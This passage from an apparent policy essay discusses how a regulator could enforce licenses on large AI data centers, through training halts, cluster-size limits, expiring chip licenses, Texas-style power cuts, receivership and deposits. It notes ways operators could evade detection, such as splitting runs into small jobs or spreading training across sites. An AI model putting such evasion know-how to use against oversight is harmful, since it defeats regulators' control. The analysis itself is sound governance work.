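The regulator could forbid large training runs but let the site keep serving users and renting out capacity. At first the company might earn more, because it could rent out the idle training chips. At ordinary prices, 400 MW of them would bring in $4 to $6 billion a year. But the company would lose time on its next model, which could be worth far more than the rental income if its rivals kept training.

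This sanction fits the violation well and does little harm to outsiders, but it is hard to check because the same chips can both train AI models and run them. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody was trying to fool the software in those settings, and nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises training.

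Even software that was 95 percent accurate would leave inspectors with many false alarms to check. Suppose the site runs 10,000 jobs a week, ten of them forbidden, and the software classifies 95 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs correctly. It would flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 500 permitted ones, so about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. Inspectors could narrow the search by ignoring small jobs, but a company could split a big run into pieces that looked small.

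Training and serving users have also become more alike. In one common training method, a model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. The chips producing those answers do much the same work as chips that serve users. Electricity meters would not reliably distinguish the two, since a busy serving cluster also draws a lot of power.

Inspectors could instead limit how the chips connect to each other. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips exchanging data very quickly, while a single copy of a model can serve users from a much smaller group. If the company had to remove the fast links between groups, inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any customer's data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss a version in which the chips themselves would not connect to a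 cluster that was too large. Ansari calls chip-level limits speculative but thinks governments could fairly soon limit cluster size with equipment outside the chips.

Slow links will become less of an obstacle to training. According to the same paper, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with the leading ones, but the training methods are improving quickly. These methods would make it easier for a company to spread a forbidden training run over several sites, so the halt should apply to the whole company, not only to the building where inspectors found the run.

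A training halt would leave another gap, because the company could use its idle chips to make an existing model more powerful. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) explains that a finished model can become more capable if it spends more computing power on each question, for instance by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 this way. If the regulator ordered the halt because a more powerful model would be dangerous, it would have to limit the model's total computing power as well.

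### Emergencies

Gradual penalties look far too slow for a dangerous training run. Even with two-fifths of its chips, a site as powerful as Abilene could pass the treaty draft's limit in about 40 minutes. A run 100 times as large would take about two and a half days, so a warning letter would arrive after either run had finished.

A regulator therefore needs a separate power to suspend training immediately and hold the hearing afterward, as the NRC can with a reactor. The emergency section of Lieu and Moran's bill would be a useful template, though the bill does not seem to cover models still in training. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights (its parameters) and operating records, and the government would verify compliance through audits, inspections or other technical checks. A licensing law could let the suspension lapse after 30 days unless the regulator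 had opened an ordinary case.

This would work for runs that last days or weeks. Inspectors could catch a 40-minute run only if they knew about it beforehand, so the license should require the company to declare every large run before starting it. An undeclared run would then be a violation as soon as it started, however large it eventually became. The graduated penalties would apply once the run had stopped.

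### Chip licenses that expire

Some researchers want to build the license into the chip. A government agency would issue a digital license, signed with a secret cryptographic key, that let a chip do a set amount of computing or run until a set date. The chip would check the signature and count down its allowance. Once the license ran out, the chip would slow down or stop unless it received a new one.

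*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. If the second processor did not receive an update at regular intervals, such as every three months, it would block the chip. It could also require a current license only for certain computations, such as those above a size limit. The government could then let the license for large training runs lapse while the same chips continued to serve users, which would make a training halt much easier to enforce.

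Ansari describes a simpler scheme in which a chip without a license would run at 1 percent of its normal speed. Another design, by Petrie alone, would spread thousands of switches across the chip, each made of fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand switches would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

An expiring license also reverses the default, as Victoria's law did for Crown. The chips stop unless an official renews the license, and the company can keep them running by going to court only if the court orders a renewal. But an official who feared the disruption could renew the license every three months.

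Ansari rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the chips would take about four more years to spread widely. If the companies started now, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. The H100 chip already has some of the necessary features, including secret keys built in at the factory and counters that record how much work the chip does. However, its makers designed the counters for finding faults, not for resisting an owner who wants to falsify them.

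The licensing system would create its own risks. Anyone who stole the agency's key could license any chip, and a failure at the agency could stop thousands of sites that had done nothing wrong. Other countries might also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off. For the next several years, a regulator would have to rely mainly on people, paperwork and cables.

### Cutting the power

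Reducing a data center's electricity supply would work whatever chips it uses, and the regulator could measure the reduction with a meter. Texas already has the legal and physical means to cut power to large data centers in an emergency.

Governor Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, four years after a winter storm in which millions of households lost power while nearby industrial plants kept running. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires utilities to have a way to cut the demand of large users that connect to the high-voltage grid after 2025, and any necessary equipment must be in place before those users connect. Utilities can make these cuts when the grid is so short of power that they have to cut off customers. Some critical industrial sites and gas facilities are exempt.

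The law also covers large users that have backup generators able to meet at least half of their demand. When the grid operator has used up most of its other options, it may order them to run the generators or reduce their demand. Separately, the law requires ERCOT to develop a voluntary program that would pay users of 75 MW or more to cut back in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. State agencies were still working on the program in July 2026 (Weber 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*). Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that notice matters for data centers because their sensitive equipment can be worth billions.

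The first important test came in July 2026, when the state's Public Utility Commission ruled on a planned 260 MW AI data center that would share a grid connection with a wind farm. The commission required the data center to disconnect fully within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. Crusoe, the developer, argued that such a fast shutdown could damage servers and lose data. According to White & Case, the commission replied that the company had accepted those risks in exchange for a faster connection. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) says the order could become a template for similar projects.

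Texas regulators have therefore been willing to put the grid ahead of a data center's equipment. But Senate Bill 6 deals with power shortages and does not allow regulators to cut off a data center's electricity as punishment for training a forbidden model. A licensing law would have to give its regulator that authority, though the switches needed to cut the electricity would already be installed.

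Another Texas rule comes closer to a penalty. Data centers usually switch to backup power when the grid's voltage flickers, and if several large ones do so together, the sudden drop in demand can cause a blackout. In July the commission voted 5 to 0 to make them stay connected through brief disturbances, and those that fail to do so could have to disconnect from the grid (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). The head of the Texas Blockchain Council said compliance would cost its members, who mine cryptocurrency, $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would pay $500 million to $1 billion.

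The same danger limits how quickly a regulator could cut power. An executive at a company that sells backup systems told Webb that losing 2.6 gigawatts of demand at once could take down the grid in West Texas. His company profits from that concern, but ERCOT shares it. A regulator should reduce a one-gigawatt site's power over minutes or hours.

A partial power cut might also hurt the company's customers without stopping a forbidden training run. If the regulator took away 40 percent of the example site's power, the company could stop all its training and lose almost no current revenue. But a company determined to finish the run could keep training by dropping its cloud customers and half of its serving, which would lose it $6.5 billion a year in revenue. The order should therefore specify which work has to stop, and the regulator would again have to tell training from serving. An electricity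 cut is more useful as a backup if the company disobeys an order to halt training.

An order to cut the site's power would also have to cover its own generators. A developer can supply hundreds of megawatts from gas turbines, as at Colossus 2, and a utility cannot switch those off. A regulator could cut off their gas supply or seal the turbines, but only with the legal authority to do so.

### Replacing the operator

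If the company ignored an order or lied to its monitors, the regulator could ask a court to appoint a receiver. Cloud customers might hardly notice, because other companies know how to run rented chips. Taking over the work of serving the developer's models would be harder, because the receiver would need the models, the developer's software and some of its engineers. The developer might still legally own all the software after losing control of the building.

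One solution would be to let the developer stay as a tenant. It could serve its models on the receiver's machines but would no longer control the network or decide which training jobs ran. The developer would lose the control it had abused but still have a reason to keep the service running for its users.

The receiver would need about $2.1 billion to run the site for 90 days at $23 million a day, or less if lenders agreed to wait for payment. The site's revenue would cover much of this if customers stayed. The companies best able to buy a $40 to $50 billion site are mostly large AI and cloud companies, and selling to one of them could leave the next regulator with an even bigger licensee.

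### Letting the license run out

A one-year license seems to give the regulator an easy alternative to revocation, since it can decline to issue another. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed something similar in a bill about electricity prices. E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress* calls it one of the more aggressive bills on the subject.

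The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) would cover private data centers that need 20 MW or more. New ones would have to get all their power from sources separate from the grid, starting 180 days after the act became law. Existing sites could stay on the grid for up to ten years, but only with a one-year "Zero Rate Effect Certificate" from the Secretary of Energy. Before issuing one, the Secretary would have to find that the site would not raise other customers' electricity rates. A company could meet this test by paying to offset any increase.

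The certificate is a weak model for a safety license in some respects. The Secretary would have to issue it to any site that passed the test, so could not withhold it to punish other violations. A company that operated without one would owe at least $1 million a day, or 3.7 percent of the example site's revenue. The bill sets no maximum, but the minimum alone would give the company little reason to disconnect.

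The yearly deadline might not be firm either. The Administrative Procedure Act protects companies that apply for renewal on time, and this protection covers certificates too, so a court might let an old certificate continue while the Secretary studied a new application. Congress could prevent this by stating that the certificate ends on its expiry date even if an application is pending.

The GRID Act would also work against the kind of control Texas has established, because utilities couldn't cut power to new data centers that had to be off the grid. Anyone who wanted both lower electricity bills and a way to stop a dangerous training run would have to let a regulator shut off the data center's private power plant. The bill may never become law. congress.wiki (2026) lists no progress since Hawley introduced it on February 11.

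For an AI license, a longer term with a deadline for the decision would probably work better. If the regulator had to announce a refusal to renew a year before expiry, customers could leave in an orderly way. But the company could also use that year to lobby and to get whatever it could out of the machines, so monitors would have to stay until the license expired.

### Making closure believable

Closure would cost the owner less than the full price of the site. Suppose a two-year-old site cost $45 billion, including $30 billion for chips that last five years. The chips would have $18 billion of value left. If the owner sold them to other licensees for 20 percent less than that, it would lose $3.6 billion. If it sold the $15 billion of buildings and other equipment at half price, it would lose another $7.5 billion, for a total of about $11 billion. A buyer who wanted to run the whole site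 would pay more, but the site would then stay open under a new owner.

An $11 billion loss is a strong deterrent only if the company thinks it might happen. Several measures could make that loss more likely by reducing the harm to customers or the number of awkward decisions officials have to make.

**Spare capacity elsewhere.** The example site's users and cloud customers occupy 600 MW. Keeping that much equipment idle for them would cost up to about $5 billion a year, half of the site's revenue. If ten similar sites shared one reserve, each would pay about $500 million. It would be cheaper to use other companies' training chips, since training can usually wait. If five other licensees each had 400 MW of training chips, they could take all the displaced work by giving up 30 percent of their training for a few months. The license could require this at a fixed price, or the government could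 pay volunteers, as Texas plans to do with large electricity users. Competitors would probably object to delaying their training, though they would gain some customers.

**Tested plans for moving customers.** To avoid a recovery as slow as Daejeon's, a regulator could require the company to move a sample of its customers, perhaps 5 percent, to another site every year and serve them from there for a week. The test would show which contracts, passwords or software prevented a move. It would also give officials some of the practice that the FDIC had and the Swiss authorities lacked. The regulator should pick the sample, because the company might choose the customers that are easiest to move.

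**The regulator could license each building separately.** If the site had eight equal buildings, each would represent about $1.25 billion of yearly revenue. The regulator could close the one where the violation happened and leave the other seven open. This works best if the company keeps training and serving in different buildings. Shared equipment can defeat the separation. In the Texas wind farm case, two data centers use the same connection, and the commission required both to disconnect in an emergency because otherwise the second could use up the power the first had released. Buildings with separate licenses should have their own meters and networks, and the regulator should not let a company that lost one license restart the same run next door.

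**Money set aside.** If recovery took as long as it did in Daejeon, customers might lose $1.5 to $2.2 billion when a site of this size closed, and several times more if chips were scarce. Before opening, the company could deposit $2 billion with a trustee, or $2 million per megawatt. At 8 percent a year, tying up the money would cost the company $160 million annually, or about six days' revenue. Senate Bill 6 similarly lets developers provide security for grid costs, set per megawatt, and get it back as they meet their targets.

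A deposit also helps if the licensee has no other money. In the Texas case, Crusoe transferred its data center to a special company to keep the legal and financial risks off its own books, according to White & Case. A regulator could find that its licensee was a similar shell, so it should also demand a guarantee from the parent company. Congress should set the deposit amount in the statute, because agencies often come under pressure to ask for less. In September, Texas regulators dropped a non-refundable connection fee they had proposed in March and gave developers more time to meet deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

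**Automatic triggers.** Japan's Sendai reactors closed under a fixed deadline, so no one had to choose when to close them. A data center license could also end automatically if the company kept inspectors out for 24 hours, failed to account for more than 1 percent of its chips, or disobeyed an emergency order for three days. Inspectors can establish these facts quickly. A trigger that depended on a finding of "dangerous training" would be weaker, because officials who feared closing the site could avoid making the finding. Even a simple trigger could take effect wrongly, for instance if a flood kept inspectors away, so the company should be able to get a short delay from a judge.

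**Smaller licensed sites.** Closing a 100 MW site would displace about a tenth as many customers as closing a one-gigawatt site, and the remaining sites could absorb them more easily. But inspectors would have ten places to watch instead of one, and improved methods would make it easier to train a model across all ten. Small sites would also be little help if one company owned them all and had broken the same rule at each. Limiting each company's share of the country's serving capacity would address that problem more directly, but it would restrict successful companies that had broken no rules.
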